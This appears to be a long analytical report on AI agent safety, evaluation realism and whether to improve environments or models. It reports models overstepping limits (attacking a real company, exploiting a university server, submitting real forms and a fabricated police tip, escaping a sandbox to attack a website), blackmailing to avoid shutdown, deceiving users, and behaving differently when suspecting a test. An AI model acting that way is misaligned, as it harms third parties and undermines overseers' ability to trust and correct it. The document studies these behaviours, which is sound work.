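Good conduct does carry over to some extent. In one of the incidents that Anthropic analysed, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. In 89% of its answers to follow-up questions, the model recognised that the company was real, but in 75% it said that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. They then replayed the decision with changed evidence and found that the model would respect a stated limit but did not look for one. More proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that forbade access cut the rate at which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was only reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

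Training can apparently narrow the gap if it uses the kind of work in which developers want models to behave well. The best evidence is that the version of Mythos 5 trained on more of the alignment environments also reasoned better in test scenarios outside its training. Newer models behave better in ordinary software work as well. When Anthropic set tasks that a model could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic credits changes in training for some of the improvement but has not isolated their effect.

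Anthropic had early versions of these environments when it trained Mythos 5 but decided to leave them out. There was weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake and no longer thinks the environments caused much of the laziness.

The Tribune reports that Anthropic began to extend its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use after further misconduct on live websites came to light in October 2026 (*Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*). This suggests that good conduct with one kind of tool doesn't carry over freely to another.

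### When a model suspects a test

Newer models' good results come mostly from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI describes one way this could happen, in which training produces a "reward-seeking" model that works out what its grader wants and acts accordingly. Such a model would pass any test in which it could tell what the grader wanted, but its behaviour in real use would depend on whether it thought it was being graded.

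The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in 2025. Its researchers made a model the email assistant of a fictional company. From the emails, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Many leading models, including Claude Opus 4, tried blackmail in most runs. In one version, the researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested.

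The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that suspicion made the model behave better. The researchers could not randomly assign the model's beliefs. The model itself judged whether each situation was real, and whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made it more likely to blackmail. Both rates are also well below the rate in the original version, so raising the question may itself have changed what the model did.

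Anthropic has since said that newer models no longer attempt blackmail in this situation. It attributes the original behaviour to online text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, the artificial test revealed a tendency that the models had learned from such text rather than from an easy environment. But a test becomes less reliable once it is well known, because later models may have read about it. Anthropic has also studied other kinds of misconduct in simulated work, such as an agent altering records.

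AI models are becoming more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In simulated hacking challenges based on AISI's incident, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Claude models were much more aware of this possibility in the same challenges. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

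A count of such remarks shows only that a model considered whether it was in a test, not that it concluded it was or would otherwise have acted differently. A careful employee may wonder whether an odd email is a security exercise but would report it either way. To find out whether suspicion affects behaviour, researchers have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by suppressing internal patterns linked to recognising artificial situations, and some misconduct became more common. This is evidence of an effect in one model, although suppressing those patterns may also have affected other things.

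When a model often suspects it is being tested, researchers also have few unsuspecting runs for comparison. If a model voiced suspicion in 950 of 1,000 runs and behaved perfectly in the other 50, its misconduct rate in unsuspecting runs could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). The model may also have had suspicions in those 50 runs that did not appear in its written reasoning.

A model's suspicion about its situation can make it behave either worse or better. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model's awareness that its environment is simulated from its awareness that its behaviour is being tested. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely, so a simulated test would make it look worse than it is in real use. If it thinks it is being judged, it may hold back and look better than it is. Anthropic's simulation of the hacking incidents fits the first pattern, since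 whenever a model did something severely harmful, it reasoned as though at least part of the situation were fake.

Mythos 5's stated belief that the target was fake may also be an excuse for attacking it. In the experiment with the 16 additions, new evidence could change the model's account of who would be harmed without changing what it did. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often invalid, and every invalid argument the researchers found favoured continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning". If the stated belief was an excuse, a researcher who took the model at its word would wrongly conclude that the belief caused the attack.

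Two simulations of similar attacks show how much the details of a test can matter.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, in Anthropic's simulation | Runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code, in AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including the use of a fake identity, so its figures should be higher. Even so, AISI's figures suggest that the problem had nearly disappeared by Mythos 5.1, while Anthropic's show it in a third of runs. Both found that Mythos 5 was by far the worst. AISI is cautious about the later improvement because it cannot tell how much of the decline comes from the newer models being more suspicious.

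### More realistic tests

The natural response is to make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI says it has built a tool that simulates realistic working conditions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used simulated scenarios to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. But in a later round of such tests, UK AISI reports, every model could reliably tell the scenarios from real usage when asked to. A model that can do this when asked may not notice a test unprompted. In the supply-chain simulations, Mythos 5 rarely raised the possibility of a test during the work, but it identified the test's purpose in 45% of its answers when asked about it afterwards.

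Developers can also build tests from real usage. In December 2025 OpenAI described "production evaluations", which start from past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The researchers delete the original model's last reply, have a new model write its own, and check the new reply for misconduct. Because the new model is responding to what a real user wrote, it has far fewer clues that it is being tested.

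Using realistic conversations, the method uncovered a form of misconduct that OpenAI had not thought to test for. One of its models sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving users the impression that it had searched for information. OpenAI traced this deception to a flaw in the training environment, which had rewarded superficial use of web tools.

Tests built from real usage work best for conversation. An agent's actions change what happens next, and a record of past work doesn't show how the system would have responded to an action nobody took. Developers then have to simulate the response, which reintroduces signs of an artificial setting, or let the agent act on the real system. Past usage also leaves out most rare situations, including some in which misconduct would do the most harm. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral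 One*, make a related point about all behavioural tests, which certify how a system acts now under a finite set of conditions. They focus mainly on systems that modify themselves and may become harder to correct. Tests from real usage wouldn't detect that change either, unless developers kept repeating them.

Letting agents act on real systems makes a test as realistic as possible, but any failures then affect those systems. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on live websites during its evaluations and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In most of the cases described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping. For instance, when a university's public analysis tool returned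 an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a security flaw on the university's server and used it to run the calculations there.

Other cases show how easily a practice task can lead to real actions. An unreleased model had a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

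In July the same model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip from an invented witness who claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, and the police department called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable".

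Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal, and a simulated police form would have prevented even those. But the model might have filled in a simulated form the same way, and a checker that tested only whether the form was complete would have recorded a success.

These cases came to light after Anthropic had tightened its precautions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes an automatic monitor that blocks a model's action and ends the task if the model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. That monitor might not help when a test deliberately gives a model internet access. In October the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It moved some public tests offline and dropped others. It also changed its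 web tools to block unsafe actions, and reported that the new tools stopped all the known cases when it tested them.

The suspension protects the public but removes the most realistic way to see how these models behave on the web. Until it ends, Anthropic has to rely largely on simulations and records of real use, and newer models often suspect that a simulation is a test.

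## Is it better to change the environment or to improve the AI system?

After its models misbehaved on live websites, Anthropic gave them web tools that block unsafe actions and also extended their training. Most developers can do some of both, but money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Changing the environment would be a poor investment if the next model didn't need the changes.

### Do better models still need special interfaces?

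In early 2025, most AI models could not reliably click on the right part of a screen, so researchers drew numbered labels over the buttons and let the model choose a number. Today's models write the coordinates of a click as ordinary text and no longer need the labels.

*Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) measured how much the interface mattered, using 300 tasks in the code editor VSCode. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 10.2% with only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and 46.8% when it could also edit files and run commands directly. One agent that had to change a setting to 50 typed the number into the search bar. The paper's 2026 version tested newer models, and the scores were 22.9% and 50.7%. The gap shrank from about 37 points to 28, though the tasks changed somewhat between versions.

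By November 2026, the same researchers found almost no gap. For *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) entered one agent design in four computer-vision competitions, changing only the software it operated. The agent placed first, second, third and sixth. They also compared using the screen with using text commands on some of the competitions' validation tasks, with the same model and underlying operations.

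| Task | Score with text commands (out of 100) | Score with the screen (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a described place in a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Reach a place by asking a guide for directions | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Mark the right part of a 3D scan, such as a drawer handle | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Mark the described objects throughout a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

Aggarwal and Welleck also cite ApprenticeBench, a test in which the strongest agents did at least as well using the screen as using programming interfaces. The test comes from NeoCognition (2026), a start-up that develops specialised agents.

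The competition results are weaker evidence about ordinary software than they seem, because Aggarwal and Welleck built the software for the agent. In the guided navigation task, the exits had numbers. In the video task, the agent clicked on an object, and a separate model traced its outline through every frame. The experiment shows that a capable model can use good operations about equally well through buttons or text, but not that it could have done without those operations. Aggarwal and Welleck were also changing the environment when they built new software for each competition and kept the agent's design fixed.

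*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 18 existing programs instead. It gave screen agents and command agents the same 440 tasks, starting conditions and automatic checkers. The best screen agent, which used GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent completed 48.2%, although it used the newer GPT-5.5. With commands, GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3%.

The main problem was the commands, which came from CLI-Anything and could satisfy only 37.6% of the checkers' requirements. Incomplete CLI-Anything commands had also held agents back in the desktop experiments described earlier. When the researchers added missing commands, the best command agent's success rate rose to 69.3%. This is an upper bound, because the researchers used the checkers to find out what was missing. The rules also stopped command agents from editing files directly, which a coding agent would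 normally do.

A benchmark for Apple computers shows a similar pattern. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of 676 tasks with a set of tools called OpenClaw, but 39.2% through the screen alone. OpenClaw includes ready-made recipes for common chores, such as managing reminders. The success rate was 89.4% on tasks that matched a recipe, but on other tasks most models did worse with OpenClaw than with the screen alone.

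### The bitter lesson

This would probably not have surprised the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, such as chess strategy or the structure of speech. This helps at first, but general methods that use growing computing power eventually do better. OpenClaw's recipes look like the same kind of help, since they work only for chores somebody has foreseen.

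Ding and Wang reply that Sutton's argument concerns algorithms, while theirs concerns the environments where algorithms learn and work. A general method should do better in a reliable environment than in an unreliable one. This reply is convincing for some changes to the environment but not others. An accurate stock list gives an agent information it could not work out for itself, whereas numbered labels on buttons make up for the agent's poor vision. Two of the best-known successes of general methods, in chess and Go, also took place in very easy environments, with fixed rules and a clear winner.

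Hand-built help for AI systems can be useful for a while even if it will become obsolete. *StateAct* describes an agent that checks a program's internal state before looking at the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, this raised the score of a model with 31 billion parameters from 7.6 to 43.2. The company NeoCognition hopes to avoid the need for such help by developing agents that learn a workplace's structure and rules on the job. If that works, companies could leave their software unchanged without waiting for a general model that already understands it, but so far this is only a plan.

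### What equal success leaves out

Two agents that succeed equally often can differ in speed and cost. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 took an average of 456 seconds per task when it used the screen and 254 seconds when it used commands. Some of this difference may come from failures, since an agent that gives up early also finishes early. Techzine's *AI agents get their own desktop in AWS* cites research by the AI company Reflex, which found that even a simple interaction through a screen can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck also expect efficiency to differ even when success rates are the same.

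Commands are also easier to supervise than clicks. A command such as "delete customer 4127" names the action and its object, so, as Zhu and Cai explain, the software can check who is asking, refuse the request or record it. The meaning of a click, by contrast, depends on which window is in front and whether the page has just moved. Zhu and Cai recommend using commands where suitable ones exist and applying the same permission rules to actions taken on the screen. Otherwise an agent that cannot delete a customer by command might click the delete button.

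Even a model with a high success rate sometimes fails, and improving the model doesn't make its failures reversible. A stronger model may delete the wrong database less often, but the data are still lost if nobody kept a copy. The best agent on the Apple benchmark solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four tries, but only 58.6% on all four. That inconsistency matters far more when the agent works overnight on the only copy of the data than when the user can discard a bad attempt.

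### Simulation and gradual adoption

Ding and Wang answer three rival positions: that simulation is enough, that better training is enough, and that AI will spread gradually like earlier technologies.

Supporters of simulation think that realistic simulators with enough random variation can prepare agents for the real world as it is. Ding and Wang accept that this has worked for robot hands and four-legged robots. They object that a simulator produces only situations its designers allowed for, that results are checked against the simulation rather than the real world, and that somebody has to specify the reward. In real commerce, events such as a delivery arriving are evidence of success. Anthropic's office shop supports the first objection, because its customers could ask for discounts, unlike the simulated customers in Vending-Bench.

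The Qwen team's search experiment is slight evidence against Ding and Wang's position, because its agent improved more with simulated search than with live search early in training. But the live web isn't the reliable, checkable environment they have in mind. They propose a fairer test, which would compare copies of the same model trained on equal amounts of data from real commerce, simulation or a model's own output. If real commerce gave no advantage, they would count that against their position.

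This dispute is mostly about training, but a shopping agent will still order a sold-out item, however it was trained, if the shop's records wrongly list the item as in stock and the agent has no other source to check.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to spread like earlier general-purpose technologies, at a pace that institutions and regulation largely determine. Ding and Wang agree that adoption takes time but predict a sharp improvement when platforms cross a threshold by offering stable rankings and an independent way to verify facts such as stock and payment. In their formula for multi-step tasks, success rises steeply but smoothly with the per-step success rate, δ, so the formula does not imply a threshold. They base the threshold on a separate argument that agents' shared skills accumulate only if the environment is reliable enough.

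Ding and Wang say that a smooth relationship in the data would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Redesigning environments would still be useful in that case, but the benefits would come gradually and depend on how quickly organisations changed.

### Would better training be enough?

Ding and Wang take the training position most seriously. It holds that better-trained models will cope with slow, inconsistent and partly wrong environments before anyone rebuilds those environments. They promise to retract their claim if deployed agents succeed more than 90% of the time on tasks of at least eight steps in ordinary commercial environments. By "ordinary" they mean services that have predictable response times and formats, but may personalise rankings and offer no independent way to verify what they report.

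An agent with one attempt at each step would need to succeed at each step 98.7% of the time to complete an eight-step task 90% of the time. At δ = 0.9, it would complete the task 43% of the time without retries, but one independent retry per step raises this to 92%, and only two retries shared across the whole task raise it to 93%. Ding and Wang are therefore wrong that their formula predicts success below 50% at δ = 0.9 "even with a generous retry budget".

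They also estimate elsewhere that δ in such environments is between 0.6 and 0.8, so 0.9 is too favourable by their own account.

| Per-step success rate, δ | Eight-step success without retries | With one retry per step | With two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 72% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 25% | 59% |

With one retry per step, their prediction of less than 50% holds at the bottom of this range but not at the top.

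A better defence of the paper is that retries help only when the agent notices a failure and the next attempt might turn out differently. If a shop lists a product that has sold out, asking again will return the same wrong answer, and an ordinary environment, as the paper defines it, offers no independent way to check. The table is therefore a fair guide to overloaded services but much too optimistic about false information.

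Meeting the retraction condition wouldn't necessarily show that training had improved, because agents could meet it by retrying more often, with no change to the model. The number of steps also depends on the interface. For example, the menu-mapping system for Microsoft Office turned six clicks into one request. Even if an agent reached 90%, someone would still have to measure δ to show that the environment had been as unreliable as the argument requires.

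So far, agents do not seem to have met the condition. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reported in July that the best model fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld-V2 and that the best result on another hard test, Agents' Last Exam, was 26.2%. The 20.6% may not be comparable with the 43.2 in *StateAct*, which may use a different scoring rule. According to Steelman Labs, scores of up to 97.4% on earlier tests came mostly from static, tidy environments.

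*StateAct* also reports 81.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. This is closer to the 90% threshold, but OSWorld is an imperfect test of using a screen. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a command line, that in another 30% agents can replace much of the intended screen use with commands and code, and that about 10% have serious errors. The result closest to the threshold is the 89.4% on the Apple tasks that matched a recipe, where somebody had made the environment easier in advance.

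These figures predate the models of November 2026, which are considerably better at long projects, as the Remote Labor Index shows. It would be unwise to base a ten-year investment on agents staying below 90%.

### Who pays for an easier environment?

Many large organisations rely on old software that has no programming interface. Amazon's cloud business now lets agents operate such software through a virtual desktop. Techzine describes a demonstration in which an agent processed a repeat prescription in an unmodified pharmacy program. A pharmacy that uses such an agent avoids the expense of rebuilding its software but may pay more to process each prescription.

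Whether rebuilding is worthwhile depends on how often the agent does the task. Suppose a new interface costs $20,000 and saves 40 cents per task. It pays for itself after 50,000 tasks, or 250 days at 200 tasks a day. If models become cheaper and the saving falls to 20 cents, recovering the cost takes 500 days, and the company may have replaced the software by then.

Reliable environments can also save money. Ding and Wang calculate that raising δ from 0.8 to 0.95 on a six-step task cuts wasted computing by a factor of 2.8, but that figure is just the ratio of the two success rates. If an agent starts again whenever a step fails, it needs an average of 14.1 steps per completed task at 0.8 and 7.2 at 0.95, so total computing falls by about half. This is still a large saving, but it leaves out the cost of improving the environment, as Ding and Wang acknowledge.

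Whoever pays to improve an environment may not be the one who saves money. A shop that rebuilds its website for agents may recover the cost through extra sales, but a public library or local newspaper that does the same mostly saves money for the agents' users and the companies that run the models. Some environments that are well worth improving will therefore probably get too little investment.

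Floridi warned in 2011 that there are also drawbacks for people who have to adjust to the technology. He thought they might knowingly accept adjusting when it did not matter much or was a temporary solution "while waiting for a better design".

The better models are likely to become, the stronger the case for changes to the environment that people can undo. For example, a shop could make its refund agent's job easier by replacing written complaints with a list of eight reasons, but a customer with a ninth reason would then have to choose a wrong one. If next year's agent can handle written complaints, the shop can easily drop the list. Rebuilding streets, or changing how people cross them, as Andrew Ng suggested for driverless cars, would be much harder to reverse.

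### Variety, small sellers and large platforms

Ding and Wang propose keeping personalised, varied results for people and giving stable ones to agents. This protects someone who browses for a present, but not someone who asks an agent to choose one. If most people shop through agents, the service for people will matter less.

Stable rankings can also shut out new sellers. If agents always buy from the first supplier on the list, and the ranking depends on past deliveries, a new supplier never rises because it cannot make deliveries without sales. A platform could keep its rankings predictable and still admit newcomers by reserving the third place on every list for a new supplier, under a published rule, and labeling that supplier as new. An agent would get the same answer each time and could decide whether to take the risk. This departs from Ding and Wang's requirement that platforms rank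 results only by relevance, but the exception seems reasonable because it keeps the market open.

Large platforms would probably gain most from the redesign. A fully equipped platform needs a service that verifies facts, a list of the operations agents can use and constant monitoring, all of which cost money. Ding and Wang call the resulting advantage a "platform moat". They also admit that smaller marketplaces, especially in poorer countries, might come to mainly supply data to larger ones, and that they have no answer for competition authorities.

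One argument for improving the AI system is that an agent able to use ordinary web pages can buy from a village pottery, not only from businesses that could afford to build a special service for agents. Better models could therefore reduce the pressure towards market concentration, provided that using web pages through the screen becomes cheap enough for people to choose it.

### Which kinds of ease last?

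Improvements to the environment last longest when they give an agent something it can't get by becoming more capable, such as accurate information, legitimate permission or a way to undo a mistake. Improvements that compensate for poor perception or planning will lose much of their value as models get better.

A clearer interface's effect on how often agents succeed is likely to shrink, and already has where models use well-designed screens. Its effects on speed, cost and supervision should last longer, especially for tasks that an agent repeats thousands of times.

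Restricting an agent to fewer kinds of situation is more likely to become a burden as the agent improves. A weak refund agent may need to be limited to one type of product, but the same limit on a strong agent mainly turns away customers. The restriction can still be worth keeping when someone must show that the system is safe before release, because the amount of testing needed depends on the variety of situations as well as on the model.

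Accurate responses remain valuable as models improve because better reasoning can't always make up for false information. A better model may notice that a price looks wrong and check another supplier. But if the only stock record lists ten chairs in the warehouse, the model can't work out by reasoning alone that there are none. Clear feedback also remains valuable. A stronger agent can write better tests of its own work, but the agent and the people supervising it still have to be able to see the result.

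Backups, separate copies and limits on permissions should stay useful the longest as AI systems improve. Zhu and Cai point to software development, where isolated workspaces and a record of every change let people inspect an agent's work and often reverse it. These protections help whether an agent is weak and makes frequent mistakes or is strong and makes rare ones, so developers don't have to predict how good the next model will be. With a limited budget, it makes sense to pay for these protections and accurate records first, and to build special interfaces only for tasks common enough to repay the cost within a year or two.

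## Does speeding up both safety and capability leave people safer?

Even if easier environments make AI systems both safer and more capable sooner, people could end up worse off, depending on how much they use the systems, how bad the worst failures are and how much time everyone has to prepare. People will probably delegate more tasks, because backups, permission limits and accurate records make each task safer to delegate.

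### Fewer failures per task, more failures in total

Suppose agents handle a million tasks a year and fail at one in 1,000, which makes 1,000 failures. An easier environment then cuts the failure rate to one in 5,000, and this persuades people to use agents ten times as much. The agents now fail 2,000 times a year. Each task is five times as safe, but there are twice as many failures. In general,

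total harm = N × f × s,

where N is the number of tasks, f the failure rate and s the average harm per failure. If f falls to a fifth of its old value and s stays the same, total harm falls only if use grows less than fivefold.

Sandboxes and backups reduce s, the average cost of a failure. If they cut it from $100 to $10, the 2,000 failures cost $20,000 a year, compared with $100,000 before. But an average taken from ordinary use can leave out rare disasters. If one failure in a million costs $1 billion, this adds $1,000 to the expected cost of every failure, a hundred times the ordinary $10. A year with 2,000 failures would have only a 0.2% chance of such a disaster, so the records would probably show a great improvement even though most of the expected harm remained.

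Safer agents may also get riskier work. Ang and colleagues argue that fear of a catastrophe keeps people from giving agents important tasks. If so, people will give more important tasks to agents they trust more, and s will rise again.

More failures by AI systems don't always mean more harm overall, because some replace human failures. At Waymo's current crash rates, replacing human-driven miles on similar streets makes injuries less likely, even though Waymo's own crashes increase with its mileage. The calculation would be different if its passengers would otherwise have taken a train. For most office work, nobody knows the human failure rate well enough to make the comparison.

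### Differential progress and the safety tax

Many safety researchers therefore care less about whether safety improves than about how much it improves relative to dangerous capability. Similarly, better brakes may not make a car safer if its engine has improved much more. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines differential safety progress as technical improvements that benefit safety disproportionately.

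The safety tax is the extra money, time or lost performance needed to make a system safe rather than merely functional. This tax can be negative. In the data-flow experiment described earlier, ending the task whenever an agent broke a rule made the agent much less successful, while blocking the action and explaining why made it more successful. Both methods protected equally well. A company under pressure from its rivals is much more likely to adopt a protection that improves its product.

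The tax also depends on how powerful the system is. Some researchers expect it to be fairly low for systems about as capable as people, highest for systems moderately more capable, and lower again once safety methods mature. If so, protections that are easy to add to today's agents may help little when the risk is greatest. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early example of a strong system defeating its containment. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how OpenAI's models, during a hacking test, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then attacked the site in search of the answers.

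### When does an equal speed-up help?

Suppose that in ten years AI will be able to cause a catastrophe, but adequate protection will take twelve. That leaves two dangerous years. An "equal" speed-up could bring both forward by the same number of years, which would leave the two-year gap unchanged, or multiply both rates of progress by the same factor, which would shorten it. Doubling both rates, for example, would cut the gap to one year.

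| Change | Dangerous capability arrives | Adequate protection arrives | Years without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 |
| Both arrive two years sooner | Year 8 | Year 10 | 2 |
| Both progress twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 |
| Both progress twice as fast, but protection also needs laws that take until year 9 | Year 5 | Year 9 | 4 |

Suppose a danger from AI begins in year 10 and the research needed to protect people from it is finished in year 12. Bringing both dates forward by two years makes the danger start sooner but leaves people exposed for the same two years. Doubling the speed of both cuts the exposure to one year, which is a real argument for joint progress. But protection may require new laws, trained inspectors or repairs to old software, as well as research. If the necessary laws arrive in year 9, they cause no delay in the original timeline.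 When both speeds double, the danger begins in year 5 and the research is finished in year 6, but people remain exposed until the laws arrive in year 9, which is twice as long as in the original timeline.

If protection would have arrived in year 10 and dangerous capability in year 12, doubling both speeds keeps them in that order but cuts the gap from two years to one. The laws could again arrive too late. Real progress doesn't happen on such exact dates, and a careless developer may reach a dangerous capability without adopting protections that exist elsewhere.

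Easier environments may not speed up both kinds of research equally. AI systems learn and work best with clear feedback, and capability research has more of it. A researcher can count how many problems a model solves, but it is much harder to score whether the model would behave well if it thought nobody was watching. As AI systems take over more research, this difference in feedback could favour capability. But measuring capability progress on tasks that take weeks may take weeks, while many safety experiments need only short tasks. It isn't clear which effect will be larger.

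### The case for advancing both

Safety researchers need capable systems to study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Because today's models can teach researchers a great deal, Amodei concludes that slowing down has become worthwhile. His argument therefore supports having built capable systems, but not necessarily building the next ones quickly.

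Limited deployment also produces evidence that laboratories can't, as Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones showed. And companies may copy safety practices that help them compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies soon took more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

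The closest precedent for the dispute is research on training from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as safety research, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. Critics said that by making AI more useful and profitable, the work had hastened the danger it was meant to reduce.

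Christiano replied that researchers have to make basic methods work before they can study how those methods fail, and that several more ambitious safety proposals use the same components. He also thought others would have developed the method anyway. His "wild" guess was that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

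One critic estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed most of this effect to human feedback. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that the public would soon have discovered what language models could do anyway. Much of this disagreement is about how the market reacted, not about the method. An easier environment could also increase investment indirectly if a successful product persuaded investors to put more money into stronger models.

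Christiano also warned about overhangs, abilities that systems already have but nobody has yet used. If people avoid useful methods, they will underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. GPT-5-mini did much better on the LakeQA questions when it had better tools and instructions, which suggests that poor environments can create overhangs too. Improving environments steadily would reveal such abilities earlier, while the models are still relatively weak.

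He did not claim that all such work is beneficial, and thought each project should show that it addresses an important failure. Easier environments should have to meet the same standard. But the parallel is imperfect, because human feedback changes the model wherever people use it, while a sandbox protects only the people whose agents work inside it.

### The case against

The 2023 essay *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano, argues that closing an overhang is just another way of advancing capability. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The technique took a few years to spread beyond a small group of enthusiasts, and companies then trained models to use it. The essay argues that this delay was useful.

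The essay also argues that small gains compound, so a little progress now could bring a catastrophe much closer. A critic in the comments pointed out that its exponential model doesn't imply this. Suppose capability doubles every year and becomes dangerous at 64 times today's level, which takes six years. A one-off gain of 10% brings that date forward by about 50 days, whether it comes now or in year five. Speeding up growth by 10%, to 1.1 doublings a year, brings the date forward by six and a half months. An easier environment for booking flights probably gives a one-off gain at most, but one that helps agents do AI research could raise the growth rate.

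Competition can also lead developers to trade a safety gain for speed. If a better simulator cuts the testing of a new model from eight weeks to four, its developer can run twice as many tests or release the model a month earlier. A developer that expects its rivals to hurry has a strong reason to choose the earlier release. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that money shapes how technologies develop and that a few lightly regulated companies racing for customers and investors will produce the worst outcomes.

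Society outside the companies then has less time to adapt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that developers might have to pace AI so that society could "harden" against its new abilities, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Hardening means, for instance, that hospitals and water companies fix the flaws in their software before cheap AI systems can find them. A better environment for agents might help with some of these repairs, but organisations would still have to approve, schedule and pay for them.

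### When capability passes for safety

Some apparent safety progress may be ordinary capability progress presented as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". To test for this, they collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine the results into one capability score for each model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

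| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer in conversation (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | −31% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

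The capability tests correlated with each other at 68% on average, so the first three safety tests in the table tracked capability more closely than a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. A developer could raise its scores on those tests just by training a larger model, and then present the result as safety research.

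These tests can still measure something worthwhile, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users. But that improvement would probably have come anyway, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve. The correlations also come from comparing different models, so they don't show how a particular safety method changes any one model. The correlation in the last row follows partly from how the test is scored, because models that know more get lower scores whether or not they would help anyone build a weapon.

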